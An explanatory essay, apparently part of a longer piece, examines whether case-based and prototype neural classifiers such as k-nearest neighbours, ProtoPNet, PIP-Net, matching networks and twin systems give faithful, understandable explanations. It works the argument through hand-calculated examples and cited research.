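# Does case-based reasoning make neural classifiers interpretable?

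## What does it mean to classify by comparison with known cases?

Case-based classification labels something new by comparing it with examples that already have labels. A doctor does this when recognising a rash that looks like one from last month, and several families of computer programs do something similar. The people who build these programs often also claim that a person can see why a program gave an answer, because it can show the examples behind that answer.

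A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a set of test results, to one of several classes, such as "benign" or "malignant". Most classifiers learn from a training set, a collection of inputs labelled with their correct classes. Training usually reduces these examples to a formula, after which the program no longer needs them. A nearest-neighbour classifier instead keeps the examples and does nearly all its computation when a new input arrives.

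### Three neighbours, worked by hand

Suppose a hospital has six past tumours on file. Someone has scored each of them from 0 to 1 for size and for roughness of outline, and a third column records how bright the scan was. A new tumour, not yet diagnosed, scores 0.6 for size and 0.5 for outline. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Tumour | Label | Size | Outline | Brightness | Distance from new tumour (size and outline) | Distance with brightness added |
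|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | ? | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | – | – |
| A | benign | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | benign | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C | benign | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| D | malignant | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| E | malignant | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| F | malignant | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Cunningham and Delany's tutorial *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (2020) gives a basic measure of distance, the sum of the differences on each feature. Tumour C differs from the new tumour by 0.1 in size and 0.1 in outline, so its distance is 0.2. The three nearest tumours are C, D and E. Two of them are malignant, so the classifier labels the new one malignant.

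Even in an example this small, the answer depends on the designer's choices. With one neighbour instead of three, only C counts and the answer is benign. A common refinement weights each case by 1 divided by its distance, so that nearer cases count more. Benign then scores 5 and malignant about 5.8, so the answer stays malignant. Using the square of the distance is also legitimate, and benign then wins by 25 to about 17.

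The last column shows a worse problem. Suppose the malignant tumours on file came from a clinic with a brighter scanner. Once brightness is added to the sum, the three nearest cases are C, A and B, which makes the vote for benign unanimous even though brightness has nothing to do with cancer. Cunningham and Delany list sensitivity to irrelevant features among the method's main disadvantages, because every feature contributes to the distance. A doctor who asked for reasons would be shown three real benign tumours, and might never notice that their main similarity to the new one is a dim scan.

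Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace the idea to the *Book of Optics* by the 11th-century scholar Alhazen, who used it to explain how people recognise objects by sight. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges began the statistical analysis in 1951. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, as the training set grows without limit, the method's error rate is at most twice the lowest rate any classifier could achieve. Chen and Shah also call the method interpretable because it shows the neighbours it found. A developer who inspects the neighbours of misclassified inputs can often work out what is wrong with the features or the distance. In the tumour example, this might well reveal the scanner's role.

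The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) counts nearest neighbours among the transparent models, but adds that a person cannot work through the decision when there are very many neighbours, and that complicated features or distance functions make the model's parts hard to understand. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) says that the neighbours themselves may be too complex to interpret when each case has a great many features (784 in one example).

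### When a network supplies the measurements

A modern image classifier measures photographs with a neural network rather than relying on people to score them by hand. The network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds them up and passes the result through a simple function. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels in the training set. The layers between input and output turn each photograph into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the space of all such vectors is the latent space. Two photographs that differ in almost every pixel can be close together in this space if training has led the network to give them similar vectors.

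When a network learns the features, nobody has to decide in advance that size and outline matter, but nobody decides what the resulting numbers stand for either. Chen and Shah attribute the method's popularity partly to the freedom to define "near", including with learned features. That freedom is also the source of the trouble with case-based explanations, because scanner brightness can affect the latent space without being a separate feature that anyone could remove.

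A reference case is a labelled example, usually from the training data, with which a model or a person compares a new input. The support set is the set of reference cases that a model uses to make a prediction, such as the file of six tumours in the toy example. A similarity score measures how close an input, or part of it, is to a reference case. Some networks compare inputs with prototypes instead of individual cases. A prototype is a learned vector that stands for typical cases of a class, and designers usually display it as a training example or a piece of one. A part prototype stands for a piece of an image, such as a bird's head.

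### The doctor, the lawyer and the estate agent

Case-based reasoning grew out of research that had little to do with neural networks, Roger Schank's work at Yale in the early 1980s on memory and how one situation reminds people of another. The first system that fits the name was Janet Kolodner's CYRUS, which answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) gave the field its standard four-step cycle: retrieve the most similar past case, reuse its solution, revise that solution if it fails, and retain the result for next time.

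In one of their examples, a patient reminds a physician of another seen two weeks earlier, and the physician reuses the earlier diagnosis and treatment. They add in passing that the resemblance must be in the important symptoms, not in something like hair colour. The example of the tumours and the scanner illustrates the same condition with numbers.

Lawyers publicly classify cases by comparing them with earlier ones. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, describes a tax lawyer seeking a home-office deduction for a client. The lawyer has to find earlier cases in which the deduction was allowed and show that they are more relevant than those in which it was refused. An estate agent who prices a house from recent sales nearby faces a milder version of the task, since a seller can object that the house down the road had a new roof.

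Leake expected software of this kind to win users over because real prior cases give "compelling support" for a conclusion. But the systems of that period did more than measure distance. Aamodt and Plaza say a typical case should have richer content and internal structure than a list of feature values with a class attached. Typical methods in their sense also adapt the old solution to the new problem and draw on general background knowledge. A neural classifier described as case-based keeps the retrieval but reduces reuse to copying or combining labels. It uses a similarity score in place of the argument a lawyer would make about why this precedent is the relevant one.

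### Three arrangements under one name

"Case-based" now covers three arrangements, and evidence that one of them is transparent does not carry over to the others.

In some models the cases are part of the computation. Deleting tumour D from the file makes C, E and A the three nearest cases by size and outline, which changes the verdict from malignant to benign. A neural network also has this built-in comparison if it computes its prediction from similarity scores to reference cases or prototypes. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) note in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* that such networks are often called "interpretable by design" because the explanation is a core part of the prediction.

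In other systems, an ordinary network makes the prediction, and a separate procedure then finds cases to go with it. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, illustrate this with house prices. A network predicts a price from features such as size, location and number of rooms. A second program uses the importance the network gives each feature to search the training records for similar houses, and shows the user what those houses sold for. The network did not consult those houses when it made the prediction, although they helped shape its weights during training, so the process only resembles the estate agent's reasoning. Keane and Kenny favour this approach, provided the importance values closely reflect what the network does. They also report that fewer than five of the papers they examined adequately tested on users whether cases made a model easier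 to interpret. *DGPExplainer* (2026) raises a similar technical concern about prototypes extracted from a trained model, which may be artefacts of the extraction method.

It is possible to go further and split a finished network's decision into contributions from every training case. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, fit a simple linear model to the network's latent space and show that its score for any option *a*, given an input *x*, has the form

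score(*x*, *a*) = α₁(*x*)·r₁(*a*) + α₂(*x*)·r₂(*a*) + … + αₙ(*x*)·rₙ(*a*)

where rᵢ(*a*) is how well option *a* turned out in training case *i*, and αᵢ(*x*) is a weight that depends on where *x* and case *i* lie in the latent space. Under a mild technical condition the split always exists. It does not follow that the weights measure relevance, because some of them can be negative, and in the theory of case-based decisions that Yan and colleagues start from, relevance cannot fall below zero. They therefore accept a case-based reading only where no weight is negative. As a separate check, they ask whether the fitted model chooses the same option as the network. Their caution applies well beyond their own method: one can write a decision as a sum over cases even when nothing in the network weighed those cases up.

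The newest arrangement uses a language model, a network that produces text. *DeepTaxon* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that identifies species from photographs. The system searches a labelled image collection for the species that look most similar and passes these candidates, with a few example images of each, to a language model that can process pictures. The model writes a step-by-step comparison, then either names one of the candidates or reports that none fits. Wang and colleagues call this "inherently interpretable". The search does limit the answer, since the model cannot correctly name a species missing from the shortlist. But the final stage of training did not reward the model for describing how it reached its decision. The model earned 1 point for a correct decision and 0.1 for the proper output format.

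### Convincing and true are different properties

A model is transparent, in the sense used in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), if a person can follow how it works. Explainability requires only that someone can give an understandable account of the model's outputs, whatever the source of that account. A post hoc explanation is an account from a procedure, such as the search for similar houses, that runs after the prediction and plays no part in making it.

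In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating two easily confused properties of explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. They argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

Suppose a network trained on the hospital's scans relies entirely on brightness and calls every bright scan malignant. A separate program explains each verdict by searching the files for tumours with a similar outline. For a bright scan of a ragged tumour, it displays three ragged tumours, all malignant. A radiologist would find this persuasive, because a ragged outline is a reasonable cause for concern. But smoothing the outline would not change the network's verdict, while dimming the scan would reverse it. The explanation is plausible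 but unfaithful, and the radiologist could not discover this by examining the three tumours.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from cases like this that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a text classifier whose "explanation" highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would do better at their task, though the highlights have no connection with how the model decides. Unfaithful explanations are most dangerous where the reasons themselves matter, as when a judge reads an explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

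They apply the same suspicion to models with explanations built in: "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." Built-in comparison does have an advantage over the radiologist's three ragged tumours, because the cases it shows can be the ones that determined the answer. In the table, with brightness included, C, A and B determined the verdict, so showing them is faithful but incomplete. It doesn't explain why those three were near, and a viewer will assume the reason is whatever resemblance they notice.

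When a neural classifier compares an input with stored examples, do the examples it shows accurately explain how it reached its answer? If so, can a person understand the explanation well enough to tell a sound answer from a bad one?

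## How do neural networks compare an input with reference cases?

A neural classifier must turn a photograph into a vector before comparing it with stored cases. The part of the network that produces the vector, called the feature extractor, is an ordinary network like those in classifiers not considered interpretable, and adding cases does not make it easier to interpret. Designs differ in how they use the stored cases after this step. Deleting tumour D from the hospital's file changed the verdict, and imagining the same deletion in a neural classifier is a quick way to see how much its cases matter.

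### Prototypes that need a decoder

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that classifies handwritten digits by comparing them with 15 prototypes. Its feature extractor compresses each 784-pixel image into 40 numbers. Each prototype is also a list of 40 numbers, which start at random values and change during training. To classify a digit, the network computes the squared distance between the digit's list and each prototype's by subtracting number by number, squaring the differences and adding them up. Each class has one weight per prototype, and its score is the weighted sum of the 15 distances. Softmax then turns the ten scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. A prototype supports a class through a negative weight, because a smaller distance then subtracts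 less from the class's score.

Nobody can read a list of 40 numbers, and a prototype that moves freely need not coincide with any training image. Li and colleagues therefore train a second network, the decoder, to turn 40 numbers back into a picture. Training minimises four quantities at once:

- the classification error
- the difference between each image and its decoded copy
- the average distance from each prototype to the nearest training example
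- the average distance from each training example to the nearest prototype

The third item keeps the prototypes close to real digits, so that the decoder is reasonably likely to produce recognisable images from them. The fourth clusters the examples around the prototypes. The trained network labelled 99.22% of the test digits correctly.

The model's predictions depend on all 15 prototypes and not on any particular training digit. The decoder produces the pictures that people see but plays no part in classification, so the explanation is only as good as those pictures. Digits are easy to draw, but *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the decoder fails to produce realistic images for natural photographs.

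### From photograph to score in ProtoPNet

Chen and colleagues' network, ProtoPNet (short for prototypical part network), has no decoder. Each prototype represents part of an image and ends up as an exact copy of a vector that the network computed for part of a training photograph. Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet mainly on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, which later designs also use.

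The photograph, cropped to the bird and resized to 224 by 224 pixels, goes through a standard convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and so roughly preserves where things are. Chen and colleagues tried six such networks from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families. They used versions pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and added two small layers on top. The output is a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each holding a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, although its numbers can also depend on pixels outside that square.

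ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all, and each prototype is a vector of the same length as those in the grid. The network measures the squared distance d² between every prototype and every cell, which makes 98,000 comparisons for one photograph. It converts each distance into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is the natural one, and ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001 the scores come out like this:

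| Squared distance d² | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | 9.2 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The similarity score rises steeply as the squared distance d² approaches zero. Shrinking d² from 10 to 1 adds only about 0.6 points, while shrinking it from 1 to 0.01 adds almost four, so one close match can outweigh six weak ones.

Each prototype has 49 scores, one for each cell, and the network keeps only the highest. All 49 scores, enlarged to the size of the photograph, form the heat map that shows where the match is. The prediction ignores this location, so an equally strong match on the tail would count just as much for a head prototype. For each of the 200 species, the network then computes a weighted sum of the 2,000 remaining scores, one per prototype. Softmax turns the 200 sums into probabilities.

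### How training produces the prototypes

Training first adjusts the feature extractor and the prototypes, while the final weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and at −0.5 between it and every other species. Chen and colleagues add two terms to the usual penalty for wrong labels. The cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any cell of a training photograph and any prototype of its own species, averaged over the training set, and training lowers it. The separation cost uses the smallest squared distance to a prototype of any other species, and training raises the average of that distance.

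The network is trained on species labels, with no information about which patches look alike. Training adjusts the latent space until photographs of one species have patches near that species' prototypes. A small distance therefore means that treating two patches as alike helped classify the training photographs, but the patches may not look alike. The cluster cost also does nothing to make a species' ten prototypes each cover a different part of the bird, because one cell close to one prototype is enough to satisfy it.

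At this stage a prototype is a vector not yet tied to any training photograph, as in the digit network. Chen and colleagues then project it, which means replacing it with the nearest cell vector from any training photograph of the same species. To display it, they run that photograph through the network, enlarge the prototype's grid of scores to the size of the image, and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. The viewer sees the contents of this rectangle as "the prototype".

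Projection moves 2,000 prototype vectors, which could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction won't change if the prototypes move only a little and the winning species leads by a wide enough margin. With ten prototypes per species, that margin is at least 13.9 points however small the move, which is large given that the winning total in their main worked example is about 33. The theorem doesn't cover closer predictions, so the only way to check those is to measure accuracy again after projection.

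The last stage adjusts the final weights and keeps everything else fixed. A penalty pushes the weights between a prototype and other species from −0.5 towards zero, because Chen and colleagues want the model to rely less on reasoning of the form "it is this species because it does not look like that one". The three stages can then repeat.

The network stores copies of the vectors it needs, so deleting every training photograph after training would not change its predictions. The photographs are there for the viewer. Deleting a prototype would change the calculation, because its points would no longer be added to the totals.

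### The woodpecker's score sheet

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, which the network classifies correctly. They show the three strongest matches for that species and for an incorrect alternative, the red-cockaded woodpecker.

| | Red-bellied: similarity × weight = points | Red-cockaded: similarity × weight = points |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest match | 6.499 × 1.180 = 7.669 | 2.452 × 1.046 = 2.565 |
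| Second | 4.392 × 1.127 = 4.950 | 2.125 × 1.091 = 2.318 |
| Third | 3.890 × 1.108 = 4.310 | 1.945 × 1.069 = 2.079 |
| Everything not shown | 15.807 | 9.924 |
| Total | 32.736 | 16.886 |

The strongest match pairs the bird's head with the head of a red-bellied woodpecker from the training set, and the second pairs the wings. If ε is 0.0001, the head match corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.0014. The rival's best match has a squared distance of about 0.094, so it is roughly eight times as far away. The weights are all close to 1, so almost all of the difference comes from the distances.

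The three displayed matches supply 16.929 points, or about 52% of the winning total. The rest comes from the species' seven other prototypes and any small weights remaining on the prototypes of other birds. The three matches alone would beat the rival's entire total by 0.04 of a point, but nobody could know that from the pictures, and the comparison still leaves out 198 other species. The figure with three birds' heads and wings shows only part of the decision, while the complete account contains 2,000 similarity scores and 200 totals. Anyone with the model can print that account, which is more than an ordinary network offers.

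ProtoPNet's losses in accuracy were modest. Chen and colleagues compared each ProtoPNet with the same feature extractor under an ordinary final layer, on cropped photographs. The largest loss was 3.5 percentage points (78.0% against 81.5%, with ResNet-152), while the two VGG versions gained 1.5 and 2.9 points. Adding together the totals of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time. The combined model is still a scoring sheet of the same form, as Chen and colleagues argue, but it is three times as long.

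### What later designs changed

Some of the earliest follow-up work tried to shorten ProtoPNet's explanations. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) introduced ProtoTree, which arranges the prototypes in a decision tree. At each branching point, the model checks the image for one prototype, and the result determines which branch the image follows. The tree needs about a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet, and a person can follow the decision as a short series of steps. ProtoViT uses a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts the image into small squares and turns each into a vector, or token. In the version that Baniecki and Biecek (2025) examine in *Birds look like cars*, each prototype consists of up to four tokens. The model finds the best-matching image token for each and adds up the cosine similarities (a measure of whether two vectors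 point the same way, from −1 to 1), so a prototype with four tokens gets a score between −4 and 4. ProtoViT keeps ProtoPNet's projection step, so its prototypes still correspond to pieces of training images.

PIP-Net, which Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) present in *PIP-Net*, departs further from the original idea. Every cell of a convolutional network's final grid holds a vector, and PIP-Net treats each position in that vector as a prototype. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes a version with 768 of them. At each cell, softmax makes the 768 numbers compete, so that ideally one prototype claims the patch. The model then keeps each prototype's highest value anywhere in the image, s₁ to s₇₆₈, and computes

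score(class) = w₁·s₁ + w₂·s₂ + … + w₇₆₈·s₇₆₈

with no weight below zero and most of them equal to zero. Evidence can only count for a class, never against it. To make a prototype respond to the same thing each time, Nauta and colleagues first train the network on pairs of altered copies of one image, and reward it when corresponding patches activate the same prototype.

PIP-Net's scoring sheet is short and easy to add up. But PIP-Net has no separate layer of stored vectors to compare an input with, as *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) points out, and it has no projection step. Each prototype is a position in a vector that the network computes from the input, and the training patches that illustrate the prototype are those on which that position has a high value. Strictly speaking, no reference case takes part in the computation, and "this looks like that"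 means that both patches activate the same unit. PIP-Net may still be a good model to inspect, but it is closer to an ordinary network with a sparse last layer than to a system that reasons from past cases.

ProtoViT is still a common baseline. Baniecki and Biecek treated it as the state of the art in 2025, and *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports that its released version is 86.6% accurate on cropped birds, compared with about 80% for the best single ProtoPNet. Newer designs mostly try to improve the prototypes. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues addressed the problem of prototypes repeating the same part, which we would expect from the loophole in the cluster cost. *OPAL* (2026) makes prototypes compete at each location, as PIP-Net does, and ties each prototype to its single best-matching region.

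Accuracy is a poor way to rank these models. In the OPAL experiments, removing both mechanisms reduced accuracy on birds only slightly, but it markedly reduced how consistently a prototype lands on the same body part from one bird to the next and how reliably it stays there when the image changes a little. A part-prototype model can name the right species even when its prototypes shift between body parts, so a high score on CUB is little evidence that the parts mean anything. Accuracy also varies with how the images are prepared. Three ProtoPNets that Chen and colleagues trained on whole photographs reached between 72.7% and 75.7%, several points below the same designs on cropped ones.

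### Voting with labelled cases

A model can also leave its cases whole and let them vote, much as the six tumours did. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, wanted a network that could recognise a new class from a single example. Their matching network receives an input *x* together with a small support set and computes

prediction = a₁·y₁ + a₂·y₂ + … + aₙ·yₙ

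Here yᵢ is the label of case *i*, and aᵢ is a weight that depends on how similar the case is to *x*. The weights add up to 1, so the result is each class's share of the total weight. To compute the weights, the network turns *x* and every case into vectors, takes the cosine similarity between *x* and each case, and applies softmax to the similarities.

The vote works for new classes because the network trains on different classes each round. In every round, Vinyals and colleagues draw a few classes at random, put a few examples of each in the support set, and have the network label other examples of the same classes. Because the classes keep changing, the network has to learn a latent space in which examples of any one class lie close together, rather than memorise what particular classes look like. On a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, the network chose correctly among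 20 characters not seen in training 93.8% of the time, given one drawing of each. Comparing raw pixels was correct 26.7% of the time. On small colour photographs, with five unfamiliar classes and one example of each, the network's accuracy was only 41.2%, where guessing would give 20%.

Because cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, no case can have more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another in the vote. In a support set of 25, even a perfect match surrounded by complete opposites would get less than a quarter of the vote. Showing only the top case may therefore leave out most of what decided the answer. A more elaborate version, with some extra training, raised the score on colour photographs to 46.6%. In this version, each case's vector also depends on the other cases in the support set. Removing one case changes the vectors of all the others, so it no longer makes sense to speak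 of what a single case contributed by itself.

Wang and Sabuncu (2022), in *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification*, brought the same kind of vote to ordinary classification, where the classes stay fixed. The name refers to two statisticians who published the underlying weighted average in 1964. A "head" is the last part of a network, the part that turns a vector into a prediction, and this one has no weights to learn. The weight of case *i* is

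wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/τ) / (exp(−d₁/τ) + … + exp(−dₙ/τ))

where dᵢ is the distance between the input and the case in the latent space, and τ is a constant that Wang and Sabuncu normally set to 1. Each additional unit of distance then divides a case's influence by about 2.7.

Suppose three reference cases lie at distances 1, 2 and 4 from the input and have the labels A, B and A. The exponentials of the negative distances are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018. Dividing each by their sum, 0.522, gives weights of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, so class A gets about 0.74 of the vote and B gets 0.26. Nearly all of A's share comes from the case at distance 1. Without that case, B would get 0.88 of the vote and A would get 0.12.

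Wang and Sabuncu use this deletion to define support influence, which is how much the standard training penalty for a prediction increases when one case is removed from the support set. If A is the true class, removing the nearest case raises the penalty by 1.83, while removing the B case lowers it by 0.30. Support influence can be computed exactly in a single line of arithmetic. Because it requires the true label, it can be used to find faults in a model but not to explain a new prediction. In one of their examples, the network mistakes a Barberton daisy for a sunflower. The most helpful cases are daisies of other colours, and the most harmful are sunflowers of a similar colour and shape, which suggests that this similarity misled the network.

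Support influence measures the exact effect of removing one case's vote. But the deleted case was usually also a training example, and the feature extractor keeps what it learned from that case. Finding out how the model would behave if the case had never existed would require retraining.

The support set can be the entire training set, a random selection from it, or a summary of it. The most compact summary averages the vectors of each class, or of clusters within a class, but an average doesn't correspond to a real photograph, so there is no image to show. Wang and Sabuncu therefore also test a version that keeps the real image nearest to each average. With one case per class and the smaller of two networks, the error rate on birds rose only from 46.6% with averages to 47.8% with real images, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary head. These networks were much weaker than ProtoPNet. The vote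 also did better than the ordinary head on aircraft and flowers, but slightly worse on dogs and on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes.

### When the vote does not use the labels

ProtoAttend (Arık and Pfister, 2019) compares the input with up to 32,768 stored reference cases. (The paper calls them prototypes, but they are individual training examples.) The network gives each case a weight, and the weights add up to 1. It then takes the weighted average of the cases' vectors, and a final layer turns that average into a prediction. Unlike in a voting scheme, the cases' labels play no part in this step. The network uses them afterwards to compute a confidence score, which is the share of the weight on cases whose label agrees with the prediction.

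Arık and Pfister varied how they trained a network to classify pictures of clothing. The network can make a prediction from the input's own vector, from a blend of reference cases, or from a mixture of the two. When they trained only the prediction from the blend, it was right 94.2% of the time, but in those correct predictions, cases with the predicted label carried only about a tenth of the weight. Arık and Pfister note that a network can consistently consult some other, arbitrary class and still be perfectly accurate. A viewer would rightly find such cases baffling, even though they determined the answer.

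The remedy is to train the input's own vector and the blend together, so that each has to produce the right label through the same final layer. The weight on cases with the right label then rises above 0.9, and accuracy stays the same. This weighting therefore depends on the training objective, since feeding cases into the prediction is not enough to produce it.

Arık and Pfister also counted how many cases it takes to account for a decision. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a model with softmax weights needed a median of 1,453 cases to cover 90% of the weight. Replacing softmax with a function that sets most weights to exactly zero reduced this to 14, and adding a penalty on spread-out weights reduced it to 3. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 91.3%. A short list of cases can therefore accurately explain a decision if the model is designed to concentrate its weight on a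 few cases. However, when Arık and Pfister reduced the number to one or two, the cases sometimes looked less like the input.

### Neighbours at every layer

Matching networks, the Nadaraya-Watson head and ProtoAttend all include the comparison when training the feature extractor. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, instead take a network already trained in the usual way and change only how it makes predictions. They run the whole training set through the network and record the output of each layer. For a new input, they find the 75 training examples with the most similar outputs at every layer. Early layers respond to simple shapes and colours and later ones to whole objects, so the neighbours can differ a good deal from layer to layer.

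To choose a label, Papernot and McDaniel's method counts, for each possible label, the neighbours across all layers that carry a different one. In a network with four layers there are 300 neighbours. If 240 of them are 7s, the count against "7" is 60. To judge whether 60 is a lot, the method makes the same count for each image in a separate set of 750 with known labels, always against the correct label. If 150 of those images had a count of 60 or more, "7" gets a score of 150/750, or 0.2. The method chooses the label with the highest score. That score, which Papernot and McDaniel call credibility, indicates how much the training data supports the answer.

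The neighbours, rather than the network's own top-scoring class, determine the prediction. Accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points in the three tests, from 99.2% to 99.1% on handwritten digits, from 90.6% to 90.9% on house numbers, and from 93.4% to 93.6% on traffic signs. The method's main benefit is that it assigns low credibility to predictions on images unlike anything in the training set. Credibility on these images was below 10%, while the original network reported a confidence of 20% to 50%.

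The vote is unwieldy as an explanation. Deleting one neighbour brings in the 76th, which changes at most one vote in several hundred. A display of the top few neighbours at one layer therefore shows cases that took part in the vote but had almost no individual influence on it. The network also wasn't trained to put similar inputs close together, so the distances are a by-product of training for something else.

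### Fetching cases after the decision

Keane and Kenny's twin systems, which found comparable houses for a predicted price, do not change the network's prediction. Keane and Kenny require the network and the case retriever to run as separate modules on the same data. Their definition excludes systems in which a network computes features and a nearest-neighbour search then makes the prediction, so the Nadaraya-Watson head and deep k-nearest neighbours are not twin systems.

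The comparison depends on how the retriever uses the network to estimate the importance of each input feature. An early method, from a South Korean group around 1999, set one feature to zero, recorded how much the network's output changed, and averaged the change over the training set. This gives each feature a single importance value for all inputs. Later methods compute separate values for each input because a feature's importance can vary. For example, the number of rooms may matter for a cottage but hardly at all for a mansion.

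For image networks, *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) recommends a measure called feature contributions, which multiplies the output of each unit near the end of the network by the weight that connects the unit to the predicted class. This can change which training case is selected as closest to the input. In a made-up example with two units, the input produces outputs of 2 and 1, and the weights to the predicted class are 0.1 and 3. Training case P has outputs of 2 and 0, and case Q has 0 and 1. P is closer to the input when the raw outputs are compared, but Q is closer when the contributions are compared.

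| | Unit outputs | Distance from input | Contributions | Distance from input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2, 1 | – | 0.2, 3 | – |
| Case P | 2, 0 | 1 | 0.2, 0 | 3 |
| Case Q | 0, 1 | 2 | 0, 3 | 0.2 |

Reference case P is nearer to the input when we compare the units' raw outputs, but Q is nearer when we compare their contributions to the prediction, because Q shares the unit that contributed most and P shares one that contributed very little. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, report that DeepLIFT, an existing technique for dividing a network's output among its features, was the best of the weighting schemes they tested.

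This kind of weighting retrieves cases that are more relevant to the prediction than a search by appearance would. When the retrieved neighbours also vote for the network's answer, Keane and colleagues take the agreement as credible evidence that the retriever has captured how the network decides. That reading is generous because the calculation uses the weights of the class the network has already chosen, which builds in some of the agreement. Keane and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to find cases with the same predicted class as the input. Even complete agreement would show only that the two procedures give the same answers, which they can reach in different ways.

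Some twins use generated cases as well as stored ones. To show a user what would have changed the prediction, a retriever can look up the nearest stored case with a different label. It can also alter the input until the network's answer changes and present the altered version as an example. This altered case tells the user something about the network's behaviour, because the network did give a different answer for it, but it is not a precedent because it never happened.

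The most persuasive example for twin systems is one in which the network labels a handwritten "6" as a "0". The retriever makes the mistake easier to understand by showing the nearest training cases, which are images labelled "0" that look very much like 6s. Keane and Kenny conclude that the error was reasonable given the network's training data. They are probably right, and a developer who saw those images would want to check the labels. But the network did not compare the digit with those images when it classified it, and deleting them from the retriever's file would not change its output. To show that they caused the error, someone would have to remove them from the training set, retrain the network and check whether it then labelled the digit correctly.

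## Why should comparison with cases make a decision understandable?

Chen and colleagues begin the case for ProtoPNet with a birdwatcher, who would probably explain why a bird is a clay-coloured sparrow by pointing to its head and the bars on its wings. They add that radiologists compare suspected tumours with typical images of tumours. ProtoPNet likewise matches parts of a picture with typical parts and adds up the evidence, so anyone who can follow the birdwatcher's explanation should be able to follow the network's. These matches are the network's real reasons, because it computes its answer from them.

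*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of part-prototype models, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable. Its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. All three describe the model, and it takes more than that to show that a person will understand the decision. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

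1. People classify things, and explain their classifications, by comparing them with known cases.
2. The cases on display take part in the model's computation.
3. The model and the person find the same things similar, for the same reasons.
4. The cases on display are enough to account for the output.
5. A person can use them, for example to predict what the model will do or to catch a mistake.

A model can satisfy some of these premises and fail others. The houses that a twin system shows play no part in its price prediction. In the tumour example, the three dim scans did determine the vote, but for a reason that a doctor would misread. A designer can build a model so that the cases are guaranteed to take part in the computation. The other premises concern people, or the fit between people and the model, and only evidence about people can support them.

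### Rudin's case for building the explanation in

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, co-authored both the prototype network for digits and ProtoPNet. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model on every input, we could use the explanation instead of the model. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

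Even an explanation that matches a model's outputs can be wrong about how the model produces them. COMPAS is a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. An explanation can also leave out too much. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an output, can look almost the same whether they are meant to show the evidence that a photograph contains a Siberian husky or the evidence that it contains a flute.

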